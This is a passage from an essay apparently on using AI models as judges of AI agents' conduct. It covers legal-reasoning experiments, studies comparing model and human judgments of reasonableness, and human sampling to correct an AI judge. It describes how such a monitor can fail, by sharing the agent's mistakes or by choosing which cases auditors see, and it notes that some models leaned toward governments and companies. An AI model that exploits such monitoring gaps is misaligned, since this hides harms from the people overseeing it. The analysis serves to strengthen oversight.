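One of these, GPT-4.1, scored 50% because it always chose the law of the state where the two people lived. This was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule, so a test that used only the standard would have given it a perfect score.

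Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one correct answer. The materials gave South Dakota judges several factors to weigh, and one judge who chose Kansas law pointed out that the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas. Other judges may have thought it unjust to cut the award to a third. Overall, the judges chose the uncapped Nebraska law 69% of the time, although it was the expected answer in only 54% of their cases. The gap between the judges and GPT-5 may therefore partly reflect how the judges used their discretion. This makes the experiment better evidence that a model can apply a rule than that it can judge reasonable care.

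Both experiments also gave the model a statement of the facts, the relevant law and arguments from each side. With a log of an AI agent's actions, the model would not have lawyers' arguments to show it what matters.

### Models and ordinary people's judgments

An AI judge may not need to learn what is reasonable from court cases. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that people's shared understanding of reasonable conduct mostly works, since so few disputes go to court. Models may have picked up the same understanding from what people write. The household surveys suggest other reasons people don't sue, but researchers can test directly whether models judge as ordinary people do.

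Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three studies of ordinary people's judgments with AI models as participants. In the first original study, people read about accidents that a precaution could have prevented. The study varied how common the precaution was and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. People rated skipping it about 5 points more negligent, on a 21-point scale, when 90% of others took it than when 10% did. The cost made a difference of only about 1 point, which could have been chance.

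The models, which answered in the roles of invented people, were also influenced more by what was common than by cost. But the effect of what was common was 9.7 points and the effect of cost was 4.4, about twice and four times as large as for people. So the models were better at identifying what matters to people than at judging how much it matters. An AI judge needs to do both, because whether four minutes was too long to leave a puddle on the floor may depend on how much weight a busy aisle deserves.

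Judging AI by what is common could also be a mistake. If a few developers all leave out the same safety check, most AI agents will skip it, and a judge who thinks like Arbel's participants may conclude that skipping it is reasonable. American courts have long held that common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for the reasonable amount in 25 situations, such as how long police may hold a driver at a traffic stop. They also surveyed 500 people. About half answered the same questions, and the rest gave the ideal amount. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones but varied much less, and some favoured governments and companies.

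| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

The models may be recalling legal rules in some of these answers. US immigration law, for example, sets a 90-day period for removals, and nearly every model's answer for a landlord's notice before entering was 24 hours, the legal minimum in many American states. A model that recalls a rule when asked about a standard will seem consistent but may handle unusual circumstances badly.

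Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. They gave the models hardly any context and told them to answer with a number and no reasoning, so the results may understate how well a model can judge a detailed case. Still, a developer that used such a model to judge conduct towards the public would adopt these leanings without choosing them.

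### When the judge shares the agent's mistakes

A developer could avoid some of these problems by writing its own standard for the AI judge to apply. But the judge still has to interpret that standard unless the developer fixes every detail in advance. If the standard requires the cleaning agent to send a mop "promptly", the judge has to decide whether four minutes is prompt. It may draw on court opinions from its training, which over-represent cases in which a puddle injured somebody.

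The judge may also make the same mistakes as the system it judges. Suppose the cleaning agent makes 1,000 mistakes and the judge would normally catch 90% of them, missing 100. If half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares, it will miss those 500 and catch 90% of the rest, so it will report 450 mistakes and miss 550. The developer might then think the agent was doing better than it was.

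Using another company's model as the judge should help, but perhaps not much. Patel and colleagues cite research that found that models from different developers give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Developers train their models in similar ways and on overlapping text.

An accurate AI judge would still lack a court's authority. Someone who loses in court can appeal, and in a democracy the public has some influence over who becomes a judge. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept verdicts from a machine they couldn't influence. They also suggest that judges may help the law develop when they depart from its letter to avoid an injustice, which GPT-5 never did. Authority matters less if a company is only checking whether its new software is better than the old version, but it matters a great deal if the verdict decides who pays for a broken wrist, especially if the company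 being judged chose the model and wrote its instructions.

### People who check the AI judge

People could judge a random sample of actions and use their verdicts to correct those of the AI judge. Let a be the share of all actions that the AI judge calls unreasonable. In a random sample of n actions, let m be the number of unreasonable actions that people find and the AI judge missed, and let e be the number of acceptable actions that it wrongly condemned. The corrected share is

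r = a + (m − e)/n.

Suppose the AI judge labels 2.2% of actions unreasonable. People check 10,000 at random and find that it missed 10 unreasonable actions and wrongly flagged 30 acceptable ones. The corrected share is 2.0%, with a margin of error of about 0.12 percentage points. Without the AI judge, the same 10,000 human judgments would have given a margin of about 0.27 points, and people would have needed to judge about 49,000 actions to reduce it to 0.12.

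A poor AI judge makes this estimate less precise. If it calls 5% of actions unreasonable, and the sample contains 50 misses and 350 false alarms, the corrected share is again 2.0%. But the margin of error grows to about 0.39 points, so the developer would do better to use only the people's verdicts. The sample at least lets the developer discover this, which the AI judge's verdicts alone couldn't.

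This section assumes that the human verdicts are correct. If several people judged each sampled action independently, their disagreements would show how uncertain the standard is.

For harms that happen once in a million actions, a random sample of 10,000 actions is nearly useless. People would do better to check every action that the AI judge flags as severe. Suppose there are 1,000 such harms in a billion actions. If the AI judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, people would have about 101,000 cases to review, fewer than 1% of them actual harms. At five minutes per case, the review would take one person about four working years, which a large company could afford.

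It is hard to find out whether the AI judge really catches 90%. Complaints and lawsuits can help, because they identify harms without relying on the AI judge. If it had already flagged 45 of the 50 cases that families complained about, that would be some evidence for the 90% figure. But the true figure could be lower, since the harms that families notice may also be the easiest for a model to spot.

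According to GAO, the IRS already uses AI models to help select tax returns for its research audits, but its controls on those models don't fully match key accountability practices. If a model decides which cases human auditors see, the sample can leave out the kinds of cases the model misses. To prevent this, every action needs a known chance of selection, however harmless the model rates it.

A regulator could also use samples to develop the standard itself, by setting up a panel that judges logged actions and publishes its reasons. American federal courts can't do this because they may decide only real disputes. A random sample would give the panel ordinary conduct that nobody sued over. The panel could also review actions on which several AI judges disagree, since these are more likely to be near the decision threshold. It would still need the random sample, because choosing cases by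 disagreement would miss those where the AI judges all make the same mistake.
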